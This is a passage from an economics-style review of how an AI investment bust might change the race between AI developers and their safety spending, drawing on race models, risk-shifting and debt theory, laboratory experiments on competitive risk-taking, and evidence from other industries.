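*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model without a single prize at the end. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. Each keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits, but it can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing the frontier.

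Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year, and another month of development would raise its profits by 4% if its rival stood still, but carry a 3% risk of catastrophe. The firm continues because the 4% gain exceeds the 3% risk. If a bust halves profits at every level of technology, the firm still continues, because it would gain 4% of $5 billion against a 3% chance of losing the $5 billion. When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both will have stopped by the time the percentage gain falls to the level of the risk.

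In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a market that grows as its technology improves. The proportional gain from moving ahead is β + γ/2, where β is how fast better technology enlarges the market and γ is how strongly customers favour the leader. With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, the gain is 0.8. The firms stop when the hazard, which starts at 0.2, reaches that level, after 3.5 units of progress. The proportional gain does not depend on the market's size, so a bust that halved the market would not change when they stop. If the firms learned that better models enlarge the market more slowly, and β fell to 0.1, they would stop after 2.7 units. If β stayed at 0.3 but customers stopped favouring the leader, they would stop after 1.0.

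So a belief bust could slow these firms, but a bust that only made AI a smaller business would not, and could even make them go further. In another example, better technology lowers the firms' costs. When customers will pay up to 5 for a product that at first costs 1 to make, the firms stop after 0.59 units of progress. By the same formula, if customers will pay only up to 3, the firms go on to 1.10. Margins are thinner when customers will pay less, so each cut in costs raises profits by a larger proportion. If the firms instead lost half their customers at every price, they would still stop at 0.59.

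A smaller prize therefore slows the race only if it is also smaller relative to what a catastrophe would destroy, and investors could lose trillions without that happening.

The discount rate does not affect the stopping point in this basic version, but it does if existing models stay dangerous after development stops. The firms then take another step only if it raises profits by a greater proportion than the rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 5% a year and another step would add one percentage point. At a discount rate of 5%, the firms stop once a step would raise profits by less than 10%. At a discount rate of 15%, that threshold falls to 5%, so they continue for longer.

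### Waiting for the other to stop

Firms usually cannot tell immediately whether a rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Past a certain point, the firms are in what economists call a war of attrition, in which both would gladly stop together but each would rather the other stopped first.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms soon stop racing if they learn of each other's decisions quickly, because waiting then gains them little. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. In their numerical example, this becomes possible once the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. The limit depends on the discount rate but not on the level of profits. Tripling the rate cuts the limit from 15 to 5, so if capital became that much more expensive, firms would have to learn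 of each other's decisions three times as fast to rule out endless racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational, since an irrational firm would never stop. When trust is low, neither firm will stop first, and both race to disaster even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they may either stop together or race for ever. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows.

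The amount of trust needed depends heavily on the discount rate. These figures follow from their formulas, assuming news takes an average of two units of time to arrive.

| Discount rate | They always race if the chance that the rival is rational is below | A firm may stop first if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 47% |

A bust could damage trust between developers even if they all stay rational. Waiting for a rival that cannot afford to stop is as dangerous as waiting for one that refuses to, so healthier companies have less reason to hold back if one survivor is visibly desperate for a launch.

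Better visibility can also backfire. When trust is fairly low, two firms may be able to stop on an agreed date only because checking on each other is slow. If news gets faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an 8% chance that the rival is rational, this happens when the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when the average delay falls below about 0.6.

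### When both would be better off slowing down

Firms can also race when both know they would earn more by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, identifies two cutoffs for the hazard of a race. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain a safe pace together. If it is between the two, they can sustain either racing or a safe pace. If it is above the upper cutoff, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

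In one of the paper's examples, the hazard lies between the cutoffs. Two firms that start level and advance only as fast as safety research earn 0.40 each, relative to their initial profits, while two that race earn 0.345 each. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.340 if it slows down and its rival does not, so it prefers to keep racing. The cutoffs don't depend on the level of profits, so a bust that shrank profits evenly would not remove this incentive to race.

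A change in the speed of research might affect whether the firms race. Both cutoffs are proportional to the gap between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety research. In the example, the top speed is 1, safety research moves at 0.5, and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If a bust cut the firms' top speed to 0.8 but did not slow safety research, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6. The hazard would then be above both, and constant racing could no longer last. If safety research almost stopped instead, while the firms kept their speed, the cutoffs would rise to about 1.0 and 2.0. The hazard would then be below both, and the firms could no longer keep to a safe pace.

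Secrecy makes pacing harder here too. If firms keep new models secret for some time before release, one can build a lead before its rival finds out. For moderate hazards, pacing continues only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

### Racing at an expected loss

David Tan, a finance researcher, goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first written in December 2025). He describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. His players are two states, but he also applies the reasoning to companies.

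Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, and if it isn't, each player loses 100. Deploying it costs 10 either way. The first to deploy expects 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −10. A player that holds back while its rival deploys gets nothing if the AGI is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, so it expects −50. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

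In Tan's model, this choice depends on the prize and the cost of deployment, not on the size of the catastrophe. If each player lost 200 in the catastrophe, deploying would be worth −60 and holding back −100, so deploying would still be better by 40. Halving the prize instead would make deploying worth −35, which is still better than holding back. Holding back becomes the better choice only if the prize falls below 20. A bust might raise the cost of deployment, but a developer with a finished model has already paid most of it.

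Tan's result assumes that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy. If the rival might also hold back, a smaller prize does encourage restraint, because each player weighs the prize against the part of the catastrophe that its own restraint might prevent. In the example, a player facing a prize of 100 should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to deploy. With a prize of 50, that threshold rises to 70%. But if players are sure that they can't prevent any of the catastrophe, they have no reason to hold back, however much they would lose.

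Sharing the winnings would also reduce the incentive to deploy early. In the example, if the loser received about 45% of AGI's value, neither player would deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two of them combined. A belief bust could have some of the same effect if it convinced developers that followers catch up quickly and keep many of their customers.

Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If it holds back, it loses 60 on average, the same as it would lose by deploying if the prize were worth nothing. It would therefore deploy for any prize, however small. Rajan suspects that the heads of the leading companies have this motive, and it could persist even if AI lost all its commercial value.

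### Money, compute and safety work

None of these race models includes a developer that could run out of cash. A company short of cash might move compute from research to serving paying customers, which would slow the race, or it might rush out a new AI model to attract more customers. Developers in Gan's model have no reason to do either, because they receive everything at the end and earn nothing from selling their existing AI models.

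Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, although a bust would probably slow its growth. If compute stopped growing at the start of the period he models, and three developers still spent half of it on research, his equations imply that they would take about 32 months to finish instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 63%. This slowdown could be one of the main benefits of a bust, and it would not depend on the size of the prize. But compute might not become scarce for everyone. When Gan removes a developer, its chips disappear too, whereas in a real bust the survivors could buy them cheaply.

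The fixed spending on safety matters at least as much. Gan's formula implies that if developers cut safety research from 5% of their compute to 1.25%, they would learn about safety a quarter more slowly. He finds that at that rate, three developers would spend about 95% of their compute on research and face an 89% chance of catastrophe.

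## Models of developers short of money or close to failure

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models a race in which each company has a limited amount of money. Spending more on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if that company wins.

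More money for each company always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of a catastrophe depends on how many companies are racing. When there are fewer than a critical number, companies expect to gain from AGI, and extra money makes a catastrophe less likely. With more companies than that, they expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out. Extra money then makes a catastrophe more likely.

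A bust would leave developers with less money, which should make AGI both slower and safer if many developers are competing, but could raise the risk even while slowing progress if there are only a few.

A simple example with these features (the numbers are not from the paper) shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer that spent all its money on speed would reach AGI in two years on average. Winning is worth 100, a catastrophe costs every developer 100, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its money that the winner spent on speed. In equilibrium, the results are:

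| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, full funding | Chance of catastrophe, half funding | Average wait, full funding | Average wait, half funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1% | 22.9% | 4.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

When developers have less money, AGI takes longer to arrive, so its date matters more to them relative to who builds it first. In a race between two developers, each expects to gain from AGI on average, even allowing for the chance that the other builds it, so each spends a larger share of its money on speed to bring the gain forward. In a race between five, each expects to lose on average and spends a smaller share on speed to delay the loss. With three, the expected gain is exactly zero, and the amount of money makes no difference to the risk.

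In this example, the number of rivals matters much more than the amount of money. A bust that halved everyone's funding and also cut the field from five developers to two would lower the risk from 28.0% to 22.9%. The figures also exclude anything outside researchers might learn about safety during the longer wait. So although the model shows a perverse effect from taking money from a small field, that effect could easily be too small to matter.

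In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said that policymakers could limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. A bust might reduce the number of competitors, but it would also reduce support for those that remained. The summary also reports that if one company convincingly commits to slower and safer work, its rivals should slow down too. A company with a few months of cash left would struggle to make that commitment believable.

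### Cheap compute for the survivors

If a glut made compute cheap, surviving developers might be able to buy more of it with the same money. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and in the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster that hurts them all.

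The effect of a lower compute price depends on how quickly safety (α) and performance (β) improve as a developer spends more compute on each, and on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises (θ). For identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

Suppose a developer doubles the compute it spends on both safety and performance. This multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of safety), a θ of 0.5 raises the chance of safety to about 83%, while a θ of 1.5 lowers it to about 77%. Nobody knows the right value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they get bigger. That is mildly encouraging, but the research measured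 how chatbots behave, not how likely they are to cause a disaster.

A bust would probably not make compute equally cheap for everyone. A company with plenty of cash could buy a failed rival's chips at a discount, while one that had to borrow at 18% might find the same chips more expensive than before. Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate discount on compute for a single developer can make a disaster more likely. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the developer wants better performance only to win. If it also wants very capable AI for its own sake, it may keep pushing ahead even without close rivals.

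When better performance makes safety much harder, a discount does less harm if it goes to the developer that is already more productive, because it widens that developer's lead. A discount that helps the weaker developer catch up encourages both to cut corners on safety. If the trade-off between performance and safety is steep enough, though, it is safest for no developer to get a discount.

Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheap compute to the developer with the most to lose in a disaster, such as a large company with a profitable business outside AI, is often worse than giving it to a less careful rival. The less careful developer reacts to a stronger competitor by cutting safety further, and the careful one may not be able to make up the difference. If the less careful developer gets the discount, it feels less pressure, and the careful one doesn't cut its safety work by as much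 in response.

These results come from solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so they are patterns that haven't been proven to hold in general. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, so it describes the survivors of a bust better than companies close to failure.

### Who bears the loss

When a company is close to failure, its owners may prefer a riskier gamble even if it is worse overall, because others would bear most of the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting. It depends on limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, set out the conflicts of interest that arise when a company borrows. This is Michael Jensen, not the Jensen who modelled compute prices.

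Suppose a developer can release a model carefully and be worth 90 for certain, or rush it and be worth either 150 or 20 with equal probability. Rushing is worth 85 on average, so it is worse for the company as a whole. But the owners get only what is left after the company pays what it owes.

| Obligations | Owners get from care | Owners get from rushing | Creditors get from care | Creditors get from rushing |
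|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 65 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 90 | 60 |

With obligations of 20, the owners get 70 if they take care. Rushing gives them 130 or nothing, which averages 65, so they choose care. With obligations of 100, care leaves them with nothing, while rushing gives them an even chance of 50 or nothing, which averages 25, so they rush. Whenever obligations exceed 30, the owners gain by rushing, and the creditors lose more than the owners gain.

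A bust can push a company past this point without adding to its debts. If all the possible values fall by half, a careful release makes the company worth 45, and a rushed one makes it worth 75 or 10. With obligations of 20, the owners now get 25 from care and an average of 27.5 from rushing. The level of obligations above which they do better by rushing has fallen to 15, because the obligations stay fixed while the company's possible values shrink. Without any obligations, they would still choose care (45 against 42.5).

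A company with no debt can face a similar choice. Suppose investors will fund its next training run only if its latest release makes it worth at least 100, and without that funding it will close with nothing left. A careful release would make the company worth 90, so it would certainly close, while a rushed release would give it an even chance of surviving.

Limited liability also protects owners when their company harms the public. If the bad outcome of rushing included damage of 1,000 to other people, the owners would still lose only their company, and the victims would bear most of the rest. The more damage a release could do compared with the value of the company, the smaller the share of it the owners have to consider, even in good times. A bust reduces that share further by making the company worth less.

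### Rivals in debt

*Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) shows how debt affects competition between two companies. Each company chooses how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before it knows how strong demand will be. If demand is weak, a company with large debts goes bankrupt and its creditors take whatever it has earned. Its owners therefore ignore that case and choose the output that suits strong demand. Brander and Lewis compare the owners to a football team that takes chances late in a game it is losing, because it cannot do worse than lose.

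In an example that follows their reasoning, two companies make the same product at no cost. The price is 18 minus the companies' total output in good times and 12 minus their total output in bad times. Good and bad times are equally likely, and a company in debt owes 20.

| Who is in debt | Output of A and B | Average profit of A and B, before repaying debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 25 and 25 |
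| Only A | 7 and 4 | 28 and 16 |
| Both | 6 and 6 | 18 and 18 |
| Both, with creditors in charge | 4 and 4 | 28 and 28 |

If only firm A has debt, the debt makes it compete harder, and its rival, firm B, cuts production. If both have debt, neither cuts production, and both earn less than they would without debt. Rivals are always tempted to produce more than is good for them jointly, and debt strengthens that temptation.

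Brander and Lewis model companies that compete over output, but they write that one could analyse competition in research and development in the same way. For AI developers, the equivalent of extra output might be an earlier release. Indebted owners would choose the release date that is most profitable if demand for AI turns out to be high, and ignore the case in which it is low. The effect reverses if extra effort raises profits most in bad times, as advertising might when sales are falling. If an early release mattered mainly for winning scarce customers in a weak market, debt could make developers less hasty. It is hard to say which case is more realistic after a bust, though a developer hoping for one spectacular launch to save it seems closer to the football team.

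Companies with healthy finances may also compete harder. Brander and Lewis point out that a company usually does better when a rival gets into financial trouble, so it might try to push a weak rival into bankruptcy. In an AI bust, a cash-rich developer could do this by cutting prices or launching a model just before a struggling competitor's planned release. The race could then intensify until the rival failed, even if it eased afterwards.

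Debt may also make it harder for developers to agree to slow down together. *Capital Structure Under Collusion* finds that cartel members reduce their debt while they are colluding. This fits a theory by the economist Vojislav Maksimovic that lower debt makes a cartel more stable. A company that breaks an agreement profits immediately but loses later, when its rivals retaliate. If it has large debts, its creditors may bear part of that loss, so it has less reason to keep the agreement. A pact between AI developers to spend more time on testing would have the same weakness.

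### Reputation when the future is short

A company can also cut quality because it does not expect to be around when customers find out. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, show that when a company's incentive to make good products comes from its reputation, debt can make it harder to convince customers that its products will be good.

Suppose that skipping a set of safety tests saves a developer 10 today but will cost it 15 in lost sales once customers notice the results. A developer that is sure to survive runs the tests. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving, it expects to lose 7.5 by skipping them, so it skips them. The choice changes when its chance of survival falls below two-thirds. The temptation is stronger if the 10 would pay a bill due this month, because skipping the tests then also makes the company more likely to survive.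 Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, similarly interprets the emptier shelves of heavily indebted supermarkets as an attempt to save cash for debt payments.

Maksimovic and Titman also find that debt can strengthen a company's incentive to maintain quality if its assets would fetch a high price in liquidation. Without debt, the owners could sell poor products for a while, then close the business, sell its assets and keep the proceeds. If creditors have the first claim on those proceeds, the owners do better by protecting the company's reputation and staying in business. This might apply in normal times to a developer that owns chips and data centres. In a bust, many companies would sell the same equipment at once, so its price would fall and debt would strengthen the incentive less.

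Reputation has never been a complete safeguard for AI, because customers notice when a model gives bad answers but usually can't tell how thoroughly its developer tested it for rare and serious dangers. A struggling developer might therefore cut spending on those tests while protecting the quality that customers can see.

### What might hold a struggling developer back

A developer that can't pay for a large training run will fall behind in the race, even if its owners want to gamble. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which found that compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses. The expense of compute is a good reason to expect a bust to slow the training of new models, but a weaker reason to expect more careful releases, because skipping tests on an existing model saves money.

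Creditors can demand caution, since they lose when the owners gamble. In the example of the two indebted companies, creditors in charge would choose an output of 4 for each company, because they care about being repaid in bad times. Even the owners might be better off, since the companies would compete less fiercely. Brander and Lewis left out covenants, the loan conditions that restrict what a borrower may do, and they thought few North American companies were under their lenders' control. But a bank might insist on control before it rescued a company. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) found that airlines' quality fell in financial distress but was higher in bankruptcy than in distress. This fits the idea that a change of control can help.

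Creditors could also pay the owners to be careful. In the earlier example, with obligations of 100, a careful release gives creditors 90 and the owners nothing, while a rushed one gives creditors 60 and the owners 25. If creditors paid the owners 27 for a careful release, creditors would keep 63 and both sides would gain. Forgiving some of the debt would not work as well. Creditors would have to cut it to just under 30 before the owners preferred care, and would then get less than half of the 60 they could expect from rushing.

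Such a deal requires the creditors to know whether the release was careful. In *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (submitted in 1991), Fulghieri and Nagarajan examine whether renegotiation would remove the aggressive effect of debt in Brander and Lewis's model. They find that it may when both sides have the same information, but generally not when one side knows more. Lenders to an AI developer would know much less than its engineers about how dangerous a model was and how well it had been tested. Lenders also want to be repaid, which is a different aim from protecting the public, and a lender whose loan is due in three months may well prefer an early launch.

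New investors might be more useful. An investor who bought the whole company, debts included, would get 90 from care and 85 on average from rushing, and so would choose care. An investor who bought only shares and left the debts in place would have the same reason to gamble as the old owners.

Concern for their careers can also restrain managers. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) show that managers who want to build a reputation choose relatively safe projects, which suits lenders, even though shareholders hire and fire the managers. This effect depends on which failures other people can see. A manager in an AI race may look worse for launching six months late than for running limited tests that nobody outside the company examines.

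Short-term funding might even discourage a company from cutting quality. In the model in *Product Market Efficiency*, a company that cuts quality saves money at once, and outsiders do not immediately notice. If outside investors hold short-term claims on the company, most of the savings go to them, so the company has less reason to cut quality. This conflicts with the usual assumption that impatient investors make companies careless. The result may not hold for a developer that has to cut costs to survive until its next funding round, because its managers would value survival more than their share of the savings.

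Most of these models concern debt, and a developer that has raised its money by selling shares may have very little debt. It may still have long-term contracts to rent compute. If it has promised to pay a cloud company 2 a month for 50 months, it owes 100, and its owners get nothing until it has paid. In the earlier example, the owners would rush the release just as they would if the developer owed the money to a bank.

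A cloud company may be easier to bargain with than a bank, especially in a glut. If it has no other customer for the chips, it may accept lower payments to keep the developer in business. But the developer's owners would prefer care only if the cloud company gave up a great deal. In the original example, it would have to cut the total owed from 100 to below 30, or to below 15 after a bust that halved the developer's possible values.

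## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

In the experiments below, volunteers competing for money often took more risk than made sense, particularly when they had several rivals. But the effects were often small, and some depended heavily on the details of the experiment.

### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20%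 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings from each round.

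The average race should last nine rounds. By the researchers' formulas, players who never changed their choice could expect these earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 60% or 90%, the pair earns far more if both players stay safe. But a player can win with little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once is enough to win by half a step. Even with a 90% maximum, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, and they can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

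Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, which were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured by asking them to pick one of six gambles, did not predict how they raced. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onwards.

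The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. People may therefore respond to a large enough change in risk, but this group also took part months after the 60% group, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and for the influence of partners on each other, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

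### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and these findings need confirmation from a new experiment. The clearest is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (logistic regression coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For someone who last chose Safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the rival's Unsafe choice raises that chance to about 65%.

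The effect is weaker in the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient there is 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise the chance from 50% to only 57%. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a participant who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the regression included the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the relationship seems to reverse. The coefficients imply the following for someone who would have a 50% chance of choosing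 Unsafe when level with the rival:

| Own last choice | Rival's last choice | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so the situation in the first row arose in a minority of rounds. The pattern may arise because careful leaders relax, while leaders who got ahead by taking risks keep taking them. If AI developers behave the same way, a bust that widened the leader's lead would help only if the leader was already fairly careful.

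Every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize, so this experiment cannot show what happens when rivals fail or the prize shrinks. Participants also could not go bankrupt, and everyone who finished received £2 on top of any winnings.

A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe does better to play Safe once and then copy the rival. The player then finishes half a step behind, with about 17 units and no risk of a setback, whereas matching the rival from the start is worth only 7 units. A real developer could not escape a rival's catastrophe by deliberately losing the race.

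### More contestants and fewer winners

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, varied the number of contestants in a betting game. They gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points each at the start of every round. Students could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20% chance of returning four times the bet. The student with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

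The best strategy, even for someone who enjoys risk, is to bet nothing, because rivals who bet will probably lose their points. A student who bets nothing will win 80% of the time against one rival who bets, and 51% of the time against three.

Most students made this mistake in the first round. Over all 15 rounds, students in groups of four bet an average of 36.7 points, while those in pairs bet 17.8. The gap is slightly more than half a standard deviation of the bets, which is large for this kind of experiment, though each of these conditions had only 40 students.

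But the researchers also varied the prize to keep average earnings equal, offering 100 kroner to groups of four and 50 kroner to pairs, so the smaller prize may explain part of the gap. Learning may explain some of it too, because a cautious bet wins more often against one rival than against three, which gave students in pairs a better chance to see that caution worked. In the first round, the average bet was 39.7 in groups of four and 31.3 in pairs, a gap small enough to be due to chance. By the last five rounds, the average had fallen to 15.3 in pairs but was still 36.4 in groups of four.

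Some groups of four also learned how many points the winner finished with in each round. Students in these groups bet even more, an average of 50.5 points. They could see large wins but not how many other students had bet heavily and lost. AI developers may get a similarly misleading picture if a rival publicizes a successful launch but keeps its near misses secret.

The number of contestants may matter mainly because it changes each one's chance of winning. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found in *Risk-taking in tournaments* that people took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. In Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment, one student in four won in the larger groups, compared with one in two in the pairs.

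### Contestants with nothing to lose

In an earlier experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*) put 120 students into groups of three, in which the student with the most money after nine rounds of betting won 600 kroner. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of gaining two and a half times the amount staked. Students who were behind took significantly more risk than the leaders, and they took more risk the further behind they were.

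The students' behaviour makes sense because the contest paid nothing extra for a close second. A student who was behind before the last round had no reason to save any money. The owners of a heavily indebted company have much the same reason for risk-shifting.

The same experiment varied how often students chose a bet and saw the results. Students in the contest bet more when they did this every round than when they did it every three rounds (59.9 against 54.7 out of 100). Another 160 students, who were paid only for their own results, bet less when they did it every round (49.2 against 59.1). This suggests that frequent comparison with rivals encourages risk, although the version published in 2014 describes the effect in the contest only as a tendency. Developers might face more frequent comparisons in a bust if nervous investors started reviewing them monthly instead of yearly.

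A struggling contestant can also affect how much risk the leader takes. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two-person contests in which each player chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They found the best choice depended on the size of any lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

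If the leader's and follower's gambles always have the same result, the leader can protect its lead by copying the follower. If the results are independent, a leader with a comfortable lead usually has more reason to play safe. Two AI developers that skip the same test on similar models are closer to the first case, so a desperate follower that skips a test could lead a stronger rival to skip it too.

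### Competition and harm to others

In the experiments so far, people risked only their own chances. Corner-cutting in AI also puts other people at risk, so it is partly a moral choice. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They then ran 45 of the designs online, randomly assigning 18,123 participants among them.

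In one design, participants received money for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could earn more by lying. Those in the competitive version got a bonus if they reported more than another participant. In another design, some participants competed for a £10 bonus, and then everyone decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). The typical competing participant behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who weren't competing. Huber and colleagues got almost the same average when they analysed all the designs in the same way.

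Four of the designs showed a clear harmful effect and one showed a clear beneficial effect. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. The designs that other teams rated as better did not show a reliable effect on their own.

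A different research team could have tested the same idea with equally sensible rules and found the opposite, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment, including the AI race and the lottery contests. The small average does not prove that competition between AI developers does little harm, because the participants competed with strangers for small sums and many would never have cheated for 70p.

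### The four changes in a bust

The experiments give some support to the hope that fewer rivals would mean less risk-taking. But Huber and colleagues found little average difference even between competition and no competition at all, and a bust that left two or three developers would remove only part of the competition. A bust could also make developers compete to survive. If investors had been willing to fund all five developers but would now fund only one, each developer's chance of survival would fall, and the tournament results suggest that this would encourage risk-taking.

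None of these experiments changed only the size of the prize, but The AI race offers an indirect clue. When the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, a player who always chose Unsafe against a safe rival could expect to earn 12 units instead of 49, yet participants were no more careful. If managers were just as unresponsive, a smaller prize would slow the race less than Gan's model predicts. But managers with billions at stake probably think harder about their incentives than volunteers playing a 20-minute game for a few pounds.

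The experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of having less money. Participants had no budget to divide between speed and safety, so their choices cannot be used to test the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that less money makes developers less safe when there are few of them and safer when there are many.

The lottery contests support the pessimistic view of closeness to failure, because students who were behind took more risk. The AI race experiment supports it only weakly. In both experiments, though, losing meant missing a prize, which is much milder than losing a company. Students in the lottery contests also received another 100 points to bet in every round, however badly they had done, whereas a failing developer may be unable to pay for another large training run.

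## Studies of competition, financial strain and safety in other industries

Scientists, garages, airlines, manufacturers and banks have all taken less care when under pressure from rivals or short of money. A bust would probably reduce the pressure AI developers face from rivals but leave them shorter of money. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, the people in these studies had careers or companies to lose. But researchers could rarely assign them to different conditions at random, so most of the studies rely on comparisons that might separate the effect of competition or money from other differences between companies.

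### A bigger prize attracts more rivals

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. A team that keeps working can improve its structure, but it gives its rivals more time to publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predict that scientists will rush the most promising projects most, because those projects attract the most teams. Gan's model of the AI race leaves out this effect because it fixes the number of developers in each scenario. If AI developers are also drawn in by bigger prizes, a smaller prize might keep some out of the race.

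The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts available before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

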